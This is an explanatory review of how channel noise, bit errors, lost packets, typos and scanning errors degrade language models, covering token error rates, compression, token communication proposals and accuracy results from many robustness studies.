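# Language Models and Channel Noise: How Corrupted Inputs Degrade Them, and Fine-Tuning for Tolerance

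## How a damaged signal becomes a damaged input

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, and it builds an answer by picking one piece after another. A vision-language model does the same with passages that include pictures. The input may reach the model through a radio link, a scanner, a speech recogniser or a keyboard. Communication engineers call whatever carries a message a "channel", and they call the random changes it makes "channel noise". Noise can flip bits, lose packets or swap letters, and the model then computes its answer from the altered input. How much worse the answer gets depends on the kind of damage and where along the path it occurs.

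### From text and images to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026), a survey by Ma, Gao and colleagues, puts the size of such vocabularies at thousands to hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a vector of typically 512 to 4,096 numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Token numbers are arbitrary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common, but the embeddings of related words tend to be close together. An error in a token's number therefore swaps a word for an unrelated one, while a small error in the embedding only moves the vector slightly.

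Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies queries with keys to score how relevant one token is to another, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each token the weighted sum of the values. This operation, called attention, is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens and d is the length of a key. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so one wrong token can alter the vectors of all the tokens after it, although the intact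 tokens also contribute to those vectors.

Images are converted into model inputs in one of two ways. In the first, a vision encoder, which is a network trained on pictures, turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, and a trained map called a projector maps them into the word-embedding space. In the second, an image tokenizer replaces each feature vector with the index of the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of reference vectors. Both results are usually called visual tokens, but only the second method produces whole numbers that a sender can write as a few bits.

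Pretraining sets the weights in all these matrices using a very large body of data, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose. To make a model tolerant of noise, that collection pairs damaged inputs with the correct answers for the clean versions. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, B and A together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training.

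### What a channel does to bits, packets and vectors

Engineers describe a channel by the probability of each change it can make. In the binary symmetric channel, every bit flips with the same probability p, independently of the others, and nothing marks the flipped bits. When a flip changes a token's number, the receiver looks up the wrong number and passes the model a valid but wrong token.

An erasure is a loss at a known position. *Token Communications* (Qiao, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) is an early proposal for sending tokens over the air. Each packet carried four image tokens and a checksum, which is a few extra bits computed from the rest. If the checksum showed an error that the decoder had not corrected, the receiver put a mask marker at each of the four positions.

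Errors can also come in bursts. Qiao and colleagues shuffled the tokens before packing them, so that a lost packet left four scattered gaps. They did this because a run of losses also removes the context a model could use to fill the gap. But clustered errors can do less harm than scattered ones. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition on Greek papyri, damaged 20% of letters and had a simple classifier identify each document's type from short letter sequences. The classifier scored 0.828 (out of 1) when the wrong letters came in runs of two to four, and 0.678 when they were scattered, because runs spoil fewer letter sequences than the same number of scattered errors.

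Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every value sent. For a signal x, the receiver gets y = hx + z, where z is the noise and h is the strength of the path. Without fading, h stays at 1. In Rayleigh fading, the usual model for a radio signal that arrives by many reflected paths, h varies at random. A receiver that has measured h can divide y by h to get x + z/h, so a weak path magnifies the noise. *Context-Aware Wireless Token Communication via Joint Token Masking and Detection* (2026) assumes block fading, in which h keeps one value for a whole block of transmission. A single low value of h then damages many tokens together, causing a burst of errors.

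If the sender transmits an embedding directly, with each entry as the strength of a radio symbol, Gaussian noise shifts the vector slightly. If the sender transmits the token's number as bits, the receiver must decide which bits each symbol stood for, and noise that pushes a symbol over the dividing line flips a bit. *Dual-Stage Channel-Posterior Integration for MLM-Aided Token Communications* (2026) models the transmission of sentences this second way. For the simplest signalling, with one bit per symbol and no error correction or fading, the bit error rate is p = ½ erfc(√γ). Here γ is the energy per bit divided by the noise density, a form of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and erfc is a standard function for the tail of the bell curve. The formula gives a bit error rate of 0.01 at about 4.3 decibels and 0.001 at about 6.8, where 0 decibels means the two quantities are equal and each additional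 10 means a factor of ten.

| Channel model | What it damages | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bit flips | Bits of a token's number or of a character | Valid but wrong tokens, unmarked |
| Erasures | Packets or single tokens | Gaps at known positions |
| Bursts | Runs of bits, tokens or packets | Neighbouring tokens wrong or missing together |
| Gaussian noise without fading | Entries of an embedding | Every vector slightly displaced |
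| Gaussian noise with fading | Entries of an embedding | Displacement that differs from block to block, at times severe |

### How many tokens arrive wrong

A token sent as b bits arrives intact only if none of its bits flips. One bit survives with probability 1 − p. Because the flips are independent, all b bits survive with probability (1 − p)^b, and the token error rate is

1 − (1 − p)^b.

The same formula appears in Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Channel-Aware Codebook Design for Task-Oriented Token Communication Over Wireless Networks*. When b times p is small, the rate is close to that product. The number of bits, b, is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, rounded up. A vocabulary of about 128,000 entries needs 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072.

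| What the sender transmits | Bits | Wrong at bit error rate 0.001 | Wrong at bit error rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token, codebook of 1,024 | 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Image token, codebook of 16,384 | 14 | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| Text token, vocabulary of about 128,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 15.7% |
| Five-letter word in 8-bit characters | 40 | 3.9% | 33% |

At the lower bit error rate, a prompt of 1,000 text tokens contains about 17 wrong ones, and even a 20-token question has a 29% chance of containing at least one. The word spelt out in characters is more likely to be corrupted because it occupies more bits, but the damage is usually milder than in a 17-bit token, where an error leaves nothing of the original. As a rule, only one of the five letters changes, so a reader could often guess the word, although the tokenizer may cut the misspelt word into quite different pieces.

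The formula also does not account for how far the wrong token is from the right one, so two links with the same token error rate can do different amounts of harm. At a bit error rate of 0.01, about 92% of wrong 17-bit tokens result from a single bit flip, so a token is most often mistaken for one whose label differs by one bit. Wu and colleagues used this to relabel a 14-bit image codebook. They swapped labels between codebook entries and kept the swaps that made the decoded images look less distorted under simulated bit flips. The token error rate did not change, but at a bit error rate of 0.01 the perceptual distortion fell by 12.3%, and an object detector's score on the received photographs rose by 1.72 points, or 14.1%.

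The formula can also be solved for the link quality that a service needs. Ma and colleagues report targets from a company's submission to 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards. The targets are for 99.9% of text tokens to arrive successfully, and 80 to 99% of other tokens, such as visual ones. If success means that every bit is right, the bit error rate after correction can be at most about 0.00006 for a 17-bit text token. For a 10-bit image token, the limit is between 0.001 and 0.022, depending on the required success rate.

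### Why one bit can ruin a compressed message

These figures assume that each token has its own fixed run of bits. Ordinary compression instead saves space through entropy coding, which uses few bits for frequent symbols and many for rare ones, without markers between them. A flipped bit can therefore make the receiver split the stream in the wrong places.

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into one binary fraction between 0 and 1. For example, an alphabet might have two letters, a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. The coder assigns the lower three quarters of the interval to a and the upper quarter to b, then divides the chosen part in the same proportion for each following letter. It can send "baaa" as binary 0.1100, which is 0.75. If noise flips the second bit, the receiver gets 0.1000, or 0.5, which decodes as "aaba". Each decoding step starts from what the previous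 step left, so an early error carries into every later step.

When a language model supplies the probabilities, the damage spreads even further. The model computes each probability from the text decoded so far, so after one wrong token the receiver divides the interval differently from the sender. In *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (2026), Yue, Pang and colleagues note that a single leftover bit error then loses the whole sentence, whereas with fixed-length tokens it corrupts only the token that contains it. In *Separate Source Channel Coding Is Still What You Need* (2025), Ren, Li and colleagues compressed text with GPT-2, an early language model, and scored how well the received words matched the original. Consistent with this account, lengthening the compressed block from 16 to 128 tokens lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.43 at an SNR of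 0 decibels. At 6 decibels, where the text came through nearly intact, the longest block did best.

Fixed-length tokens take up surprisingly little space. Yue and colleagues assume 16 bits for a token that averages four characters, or about 4 bits per character. Arithmetic coding with a small language model took 4.8 bits per character on the short sentences in their experiments. A compressor that keeps a dictionary across packets needs only about 2.8 bits per character on long text, but one lost packet spoils the decompression of every packet that follows. Fixed-length tokens keep errors from spreading only within the stream, however. Once a wrong token is in the prompt, the model conditions its whole answer on it.

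### Why errors reach a model at all

On an ordinary connection, a damaged signal usually does not become a damaged input. The sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct most errors. A checksum detects the remaining errors, and the receiver requests the failed block again. TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, also resends lost packets and restores their order. A prompt typed into a chatbot therefore arrives intact, though sometimes late, or not at all. Mobile networks can also compress the data before adding the redundant bits, so a flipped bit would often corrupt compressed data rather than a single token.

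Errors get through where a designer leaves out one of these safeguards. Live video and audio often use UDP, a protocol that does not resend lost packets, because a late packet is useless to them. When a sender transmits embeddings as analogue signal strengths, there is no exact bit pattern to check. Typos and misread letters enter the text before it is sent, so the network delivers them unchanged.

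Proponents of token communication would deliberately leave out safeguards. They treat the token as the unit of transmission and have a model at the receiver fill in what is missing. Their aim is to avoid the extra transmissions that resending requires. If a share PER of all packets fails, the sender transmits each packet 1/(1 − PER) times on average, which is 1.25 times at 20% loss and 1.67 times at 40%. Qiao and colleagues sent every packet once and had the receiver guess the missing content. At 20% loss, this raised the number of image pixels delivered per transmitted bit by 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from eliminating repeats. At 40% loss, a measure of how well the picture's meaning survived fell by only 4.2%. The test made the receiver's task easier by also giving it each image's class label, such as a breed of dog, over a separate channel that the simulation assumed to be perfect.

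The saving in time is less certain. In the same study, sending one image took 43.7 milliseconds at 6 decibels, where 40% of the packets failed, and 26.7 milliseconds at 9 decibels, where few did, so resending added about 17 milliseconds in the worst case. The computation took an estimated 19.2 or 34.9 milliseconds, depending on the chip. This does not show that guessing is faster on a short link, though the comparison is rough because the transmission times leave out the wait for each repeat request, and a system that resends tokens also needs some of the computation to turn them back into a picture. The case for guessing is stronger over long distances. Yue and colleagues put the round trip for a repeat at milliseconds in mobile networks and at seconds to minutes for satellites and deep space.

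Fu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Token Communications (TokCom)*, call the underlying principle generative reliability, meaning that the link should preserve task performance and deliver exact symbols only as far as the task needs them. The main danger they name is that a model may fill a gap with a word that fits the grammar but reverses the meaning, for instance by turning a negative command to a robot into a positive one. Unlike a checksum failure, this error isn't visible, and if another AI system takes the output as its input, it receives the error too. Fu and colleagues suggest sending compact numerical summaries of the intended meaning as a check, or taking a majority vote among several small models. The summaries would also have to arrive undamaged, so some conventional protection seems hard to avoid.

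Ren and colleagues defend the conventional arrangement, in which compression and error correction are separate steps. They compared it with networks that learn both jobs together and send vectors of real numbers. They argue that the usual comparison favours the learned systems, because a 16-bit number takes about sixteen times the energy of a bit, a difference of 12 decibels. With energy equalised, the conventional system reproduced text better under plain Gaussian noise. Under Rayleigh fading it still matched more words, but at low SNR it scored lower on similarity of meaning. The result depends heavily on the 12-decibel adjustment, which would not apply to a link that sends each number as one analogue signal strength. It is therefore evidence against learned coding on digital hardware, but weaker evidence about analogue links.

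Yue and colleagues object for a different reason: without an explicit code, the receiver has no independent way to check what it has decoded. They do not reject language models, though. In their simulations, a standard error-correcting code decoded with help from a language model reached a failure rate of one block in a thousand at 2.8 decibels, while the same code alone needed 6.2. They also compared one long code over a whole sentence with four short codes and a model that rebuilt failed segments. At 0 decibels, the result's similarity to the original was 0.04 with the long code and about 0.7 with the segmented version. Above roughly 1.3 decibels, however, the long code delivered fewer faulty blocks.

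Much of the dispute depends on what the tokens are for. A wrong patch in the background of a photograph does little harm and may not be worth resending. Conventional correction and retransmission look much more justified for a number, a name or a negation, where an error matters more.

### Typos and misread letters as stand-ins

Much of the evidence on language models and damaged text involves no communication channel. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite errors in scanning, speech transcription and copying as motivation, then delete words, replace them with function words, shuffle letters or insert irrelevant sentences. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, use random characters, neighbouring-key typos, scanning errors such as "m" for "rn", and dropped words. Such edits are easy to make, and an experimenter can set their rate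 exactly, but they differ from channel errors in important ways.

Mistakes made by people and recognition software resemble the original. A typist hits a nearby key and a scanner confuses similar shapes, but a bit flip depends on neither key position nor shape. In the common 8-bit encoding, one flip turns "e" into "d", "g", "a", "m", "u", "E", a percent sign or a byte outside the basic character set. Of those letters, only "d" is next to "e" on an English keyboard. Random character replacement comes closest to this kind of error. A flip in a 17-bit token number is unlike any typing error because it replaces the whole token with an unrelated one.

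Dropped words are a poor copy of lost packets as well. When an experimenter deletes a word, nothing shows where it was, whereas a receiver that misses a packet can mark the gap. Speech recognisers both drop and add words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested nine recognition systems on English recorded in quiet and found 1.9 to 5.8% wrong words, 1.1 to 2.7% missing words and 0.7 to 6.0% extra ones. Bit flips in fixed-length tokens neither add nor remove tokens. These stand-ins for channel noise are not interchangeable with one another either. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, warns that robustness to speech-recognition errors does not guarantee robustness to typing errors.

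Scanning errors have changed with the technology. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, collected 61 million errors from seven text-recognition systems in 16 languages. Where they could count real words, wrong letters from a general vision-language model formed real words far more often than chance would predict, while those from a conventional recogniser did so at close to the chance rate. An error such as "strategicallv" is easy to spot, but a wrong name is not, and a list of random misspellings contains few errors that are as hard to spot as a wrong name.

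Real errors also cluster. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* compared the output of a handwriting recogniser with artificial copies that had the same number of errors scattered at random. The recogniser's errors lowered the score of the letter-sequence classifier from 0.861 to 0.823, while the scattered errors lowered it to 0.501. The score of a small pretrained transformer that reads text byte by byte fell from 0.767 to 0.680 with the recogniser's errors and to 0.384 with the scattered ones. Both are modest classifiers trained on clean Greek text, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large language models. But tests with scattered artificial errors can badly overstate the harm that a real recogniser does. Independent bit flips in uncompressed characters do produce scattered errors, so figures from real recognisers would understate their harm.

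## How fast text models get worse as corruption rises

A degradation curve plots a model's performance against the amount of damage in its input. Some researchers measure how far the model's next-token predictions shift when the input changes, while others count how many questions it still answers correctly. Measuring the shift requires no test questions and detects small effects, but predictions can shift a lot without changing the answer, so accuracy is closer to what a user cares about. Except in one comparison of tokenizers, the experiments below used models as released, without extra training on damaged text. The damage was artificial and consisted of typos, swapped letters, missing words and inserted symbols.

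### A curve fitted to eighteen models

Tao and colleagues measured how much corrupted text shifted the predictions of 18 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They corrupted 1,000 sentences from news reports, encyclopaedia articles, film reviews and other collections at 13 rates, written ε, between 0 and 0.5. Under character noise, ε is the chance that a random character replaces the original, and under word dropout it is the chance that a word disappears. They also tested eight of the models on keyboard typos and scanning errors.

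For each sentence they compared P, the model's probabilities for the next token after the clean text, with Q, the probabilities after the damaged text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when P and Q agree, and ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has a chance under both. For a sense of scale, suppose that only two tokens are possible and the clean text gives one of them 95%. A divergence of 0.17 then means that its probability has dropped to about 45%, and 0.29 means that it has dropped to 25%. At ε = 0.1, the average divergence was 0.17 under word dropout and 0.30 under character noise.

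Tao and colleagues then plotted 1 − JS, which starts at 1 and falls, and fitted it with

A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A).

The expression equals 1 at ε = 0 and decays exponentially toward a floor of 1 − A as ε rises. The constant k sets how fast it decays, with the curve halfway to the floor at ε = ln 2/k. For the language models, A was between 0.53 and 0.75. The floor is high partly because the JS divergence is at most 0.69, which keeps 1 − JS above 0.3 however bad the text becomes.

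The constants are easier to interpret for sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector so that a program can compare meanings. Tao and colleagues scored nine of these models on how well their similarity ratings matched human ones. A was about 1, so the fitted score falls towards zero as corruption rises. Under word dropout, k was between 1.41 and 1.57, so the score halves when 44 to 49% of the words are missing. Under character noise, k was between 5.7 and 8.7, so the score halves when 8 to 12% of the characters are wrong.

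The language models agreed closely with one another. Tao and colleagues measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation across models by the mean at each noise level, then averaging the results. The spread was 2.0% for word dropout, 4.8% for character noise, 5.5% for keyboard typos and 4.6% for scanning errors. They conclude that nearly all the models follow one curve when words go missing, but differ more in their response to wrong characters. The gap between words and characters was in the same direction but much smaller when they divided each model's divergence by its own saturation level, which gave spreads of 5.7% for words and 7.0% for characters.

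Even under character noise, less than 5% of the variation between individual measurements came from the choice of model. The rest came from the sentence and from where the noise fell. An average curve fitted to all the models but one predicted the remaining model's divergence with a mean error of 3.5%. Tao and colleagues caution that a forecast of divergence guarantees nothing about accuracy.

### How one wrong character changes several tokens

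Missing words and wrong characters differ largely because of the tokenizer. All 18 models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges, learned in advance from a body of text. Suppose that a toy tokenizer has learned four merges, in this order: t + r, a + i, ai + n, and tr + ain. It assembles the word "train" like this:

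t r a i n → tr a i n → tr ai n → tr ain → train

The model receives a single token. If noise turns the "i" into an "x", only the first merge still applies:

t r a x n → tr a x n

The model now receives four tokens, and none of them is the original one. The token-edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one token sequence into the other. Here it is four, because one token is replaced and three are inserted, while deleting the whole word would give a distance of only one.

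Tao and colleagues found that character noise produced a token-edit distance four to ten times larger than word dropout did at the same corruption rate ε. At ε = 0.1, character noise caused 0.66 to 0.86 edits per original token in the five tokenizers they tested, compared with about 0.1 for word dropout. Much of this gap arises because ε is a share of characters for character noise but a share of words for dropout. Replacing 10% of characters alters about 41% of five-letter words, while dropout at the same rate removes only 10% of words. Each wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7, so the change in how tokenizers split the text accounts for a factor of roughly two or three.

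Further tests on embedding models support the mechanism. Under character noise, the spread across all nine models was 14.2%, but it was only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups of models that each shared a tokenizer. Tao and colleagues also packed the same number of wrong characters into longer runs. With runs of 12, the edits per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This may be one reason why clustered errors can do less harm than scattered ones, as happened with the Greek papyri.

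In the most direct test, three models with ordinary tokenizers received the same training as CANINE, a model that reads single characters and so has no larger tokens for errors to break. Reading characters clearly helped when 10% of characters were wrong, as CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text while the others kept 49 to 55%. With 10% of words missing, all four kept between 85 and 90%.

Tao and colleagues add that token distance only partly explains how far an edit moves a sentence's vector. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the vector about three times as far, presumably because a misspelt word still carries some trace of its meaning, unlike a deleted one.

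Large models cope well with strange token boundaries when the letters are correct, which is a second reason not to blame the re-cutting alone. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school maths problems from GSM8K, a widely used test whose answers are numbers. They cut the text into single-character tokens without changing a letter. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%.

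### How many answers go wrong

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured accuracy directly. They put one typo in each of 5 to 30% of the words in a prompt, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. Besides GSM8K, they used three tests with fixed options. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA offers two ways of doing an everyday physical task, and HellaSwag offers four continuations of a text. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, one of their four main models.

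| Words damaged | BoolQ, wrong keys | PIQA, wrong keys | HellaSwag, wrong keys | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 53.9% | 46.1% | 33.8% |
| 30% | 54.9% | 49.4% | 36.0% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

When Zhu and colleagues instead inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", accuracy hardly changed at any insertion rate, so longer prompts did not cause the earlier drop.

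They conclude that multi-step mathematics is the most fragile task, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Mathematics loses the most percentage points, but a model that has understood nothing still scores about 50% on PIQA by guessing, and close to zero on GSM8K. Subtracting the guessing score changes the ranking. With wrong keys in 10% of words, Qwen3.5-9B kept 84% of its clean score on GSM8K, but only 57% of its margin over guessing on PIQA. With swapped letters, the figures were 67% and 56%. At 30% damage, its PIQA answers were no better than guessing, while it still solved about a fifth of the GSM8K problems.

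There is better evidence that the location of the damage matters. Zhu and colleagues took GSM8K problems that a model had solved in clean form and swapped letters or digits in 10% of the words. The model failed 77% of the time when the damage hit a number and 33% of the time when it did not. They also used problems padded with irrelevant sentences and damaged either the relevant part or an equally long stretch of padding. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the relevant part was damaged and by 2.5 points when the padding was, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

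A number in a maths problem often appears only once and can't be inferred from the surrounding text if it is corrupted. A corrupted number also tends to look like any other number. For example, in the common 8-bit encoding, three of the eight possible single-bit flips turn a "4" into "5", "6" or "0".

Damage that leaves words whole does less harm than damage that changes their letters. *ArithmAttack* (2025) added punctuation marks at random positions in maths problems, in amounts equal to 10, 30 or 50% of the text's length. At 50%, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.3% to 77.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 49.7% to 35.6% for Gemma 2. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on the same problems when 10% of the words contained wrong keys. The prompts differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

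### Junk between the letters, and a warning about it

Zhuo and colleagues wanted to know whether exam websites could stop candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They inserted one, two or three control characters, which are invisible on screen, after every character of a GSM8K problem. The word "the" then reaches the model as at least six tokens, half of them junk. The table gives accuracy by the number of control characters inserted after each real one. "Thinking" means the model writes out extended reasoning before answering.

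| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

All five models score within three points of each other on clean text, so clean accuracy is almost no help in predicting how well they tolerate this kind of noise. The corrupted text still contains every original character in order, and a simple program could remove the rest. The models fail to find information that is present, whereas the tests with wrong keys remove some of the information.

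That difference may explain why warning a model about the noise has mixed effects. Zhuo and colleagues told models that the text contained many meaningless characters and instructed them to remove these before solving the problem. With one junk character per letter, Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and to 78.8% when the prompt also included a worked example of the clean-up. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. At three junk characters per letter, the instruction made almost no difference for either model.

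Zhu and colleagues tried a similar warning on Llama-3.1-8B with typos in 10% of the words. Accuracy fell further in all four conditions, by another 15 and 8 points on BoolQ and another 4 and 7 on GSM8K. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the smaller drops could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. A model can follow a rule such as "drop the control characters", but no comparable rule restores a mistyped word. The model in this test was also much smaller.

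Zhuo and colleagues also found that irregular noise can do more harm than regular noise. When they inserted a random number of junk characters between zero and two, instead of exactly one, the average amount of noise stayed the same, but the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without thinking fell from 43.4% to 25.8%. Channel noise is random as well, so tests with regular noise probably underestimate its effect. Noise can also do more harm in longer inputs. When they put harmless background text before each problem and added one junk character per letter throughout, accuracy fell to 5.2% with the longest text, although the same text without noise lowered accuracy by less than one point. A noise level that a model tolerates in a short question may therefore make it fail on a long document.

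### Illegible instructions and familiar problems

Sometimes a model does well on text that no person could read. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, corrupted the instruction in a translation request and tested six models on three language pairs. The models frequently produced valid translations even when characters were replaced at random with a probability of 0.7 or more. However, the sentence to translate and the names of the two languages stayed clean, and these are usually enough to guess the task.

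With milder damage, low scores mostly came from models adding commentary or repeating the prompt, while the translations themselves changed little. Random character errors hurt most, and clumsy phrasing had almost no effect. The choice among four correctly spelt instructions mattered more than most realistic mistakes. An instruction is highly redundant in this setting, so we can infer little from these results about damage to the content itself.

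Models can also keep performing well on corrupted text because they remember the original from training. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) corrupted LeetCode programming problems and averaged the results over typos, deleted words and cut-off text. They compared 20 old problems, which were almost certainly in the training data of all five models, with 20 published after the models' release. Performance halved at a corruption rate of 0.29 on the new problems and 0.70 on the old ones. At rates above 0.7, the models solved none of the new problems in 900 attempts, but still solved old ones 122 times.

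The models were evidently recognising old problems from fragments and reproducing the solutions from memory. In a separate check, Sendyka and colleagues rewrote a famous problem about the joint median of two sorted lists so that it asked for the median of each list separately, and all five models answered the original version.

Memorisation may also affect the other curves, because GSM8K dates from 2021 and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used in several noise studies, dates from 2020. If models have partly memorised these tests, their scores will fall more slowly as corruption rises than they would on a user's own question. Memorisation is not the only influence, since performance on MATH, another old and well-known test, halved at a corruption rate of just 0.19. Sendyka and colleagues point out that MATH questions are four to six times shorter than the programming problems, so each lost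 word removes more of the question.

### Larger and newer models

For *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect 500 real messages to chatbots. It found typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in more than 40% of them. The researchers then added noise to 1,000 MMLU questions. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 2.5 to 8.2%, depending on the kind of noise, and grammatical mistakes did the least harm. At similar word error rates, simulated scanning errors hurt more than simulated speech-recognition errors. The researchers attributed this difference to the tokenizer, since speech recognisers usually output whole words.

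Scanning errors look milder in the later experiments of Zhu and colleagues. With Llama-3.3-70B, scanning errors in 20% of words broke up more tokens than any other noise they tried on that model, but GSM8K accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Swapping letters in 10% of words broke up far fewer tokens but lowered accuracy to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fragments left by scanning errors had already appeared in the model's training data. The sample was only 100 questions, but the result is another sign that the number of broken tokens does not by itself determine how much accuracy falls.

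Whether larger models tolerate corruption better depends on the measurement. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models within each family were consistently more tolerant of inserted characters. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, wrong-key typos in 10% of words lowered Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score by about one point, compared with 18 for Llama-3.1-8B, but swapped letters still lowered the larger model's score by 13.

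*LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark of noisy and altered questions, found no reliable link between model size and tolerance of typos. Accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no clear trend. The paper's explanation is that the difficulty of the questions affects accuracy more than the typos do. A model that already scores near chance also has little accuracy to lose.

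The shift in predictions follows a different pattern again. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, Tao and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.31 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.36 for the 72-billion-parameter version when 10% of characters were wrong. The largest models' predictions shifted most, possibly because larger models make more confident predictions, so their confidence can drop further. A small divergence is not evidence that a model's answers are good.

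Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, on 100 questions from each of their four tasks. With wrong-key typos in 10% of words, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with swapped letters it fell to 85.8%. With extended reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with wrong-key typos and 81.8% with swapped letters. They argue that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

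The sample is small, so chance could explain part of the difference between the two modes. The result also conflicts with the table of inserted characters, where thinking helped Qwen3-30B with one junk character per letter. Perhaps extra reasoning helps more when the original text is still recoverable than when a letter or digit is wrong. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, so these figures do not describe the newest systems.

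Two other studies reached different conclusions about whether commercial models tolerate noise better than open ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered even the largest models' scores on multiple-choice tests by several points, and that commercial models lost about as much as open ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, found commercial models more robust than open ones on school maths problems with the kinds of disorder that real users produce. They also raised accuracy by 2 to 12% by prompting models to tidy up the problem before solving it. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of noise. Irrelevant details and poor organisation leave the words and numbers readable, so a capable model can sort them out, while a typo may make a fact unreadable when it appears only once.

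### From damaged words to bit error rates

None of the accuracy figures above comes from flipped bits or lost packets. Some work on wireless links assumes the effect of bit errors instead of measuring it. In *JPPO++*, You, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how a phone should compress a prompt and how much power it should use to send it to a language model. One part of their quality score multiplies the share of the prompt left after compression by one minus the bit error probability, so a bit error rate of 0.01 lowers that part by only 1%. At the same rate, about 16% of 17-bit tokens would arrive wrong, and the curves above suggest that this much damage can spoil far more than 1% of the answers.

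For text sent as uncompressed 8-bit characters without error correction, the earlier formula for token errors gives a rough conversion from damaged words to bit error rate. With 40 bits to a five-letter word, damage to 5% of words corresponds to a bit error rate of about 0.0013, 10% to 0.0026 and 30% to 0.009. With one bit per symbol and no fading, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.6 decibels at 5% damage and 4.5 decibels at 30%. Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score fell from 76% to 19% as the share of words with wrong-key typos rose from 5% to 30%. If bit flips did similar harm, a drop of about 2 decibels would turn a mildly impaired service into a useless one.

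Bit flips would probably do somewhat more harm than mistyped keys, because they also produce symbols, control codes and invalid bytes, and can destroy the spaces between words.

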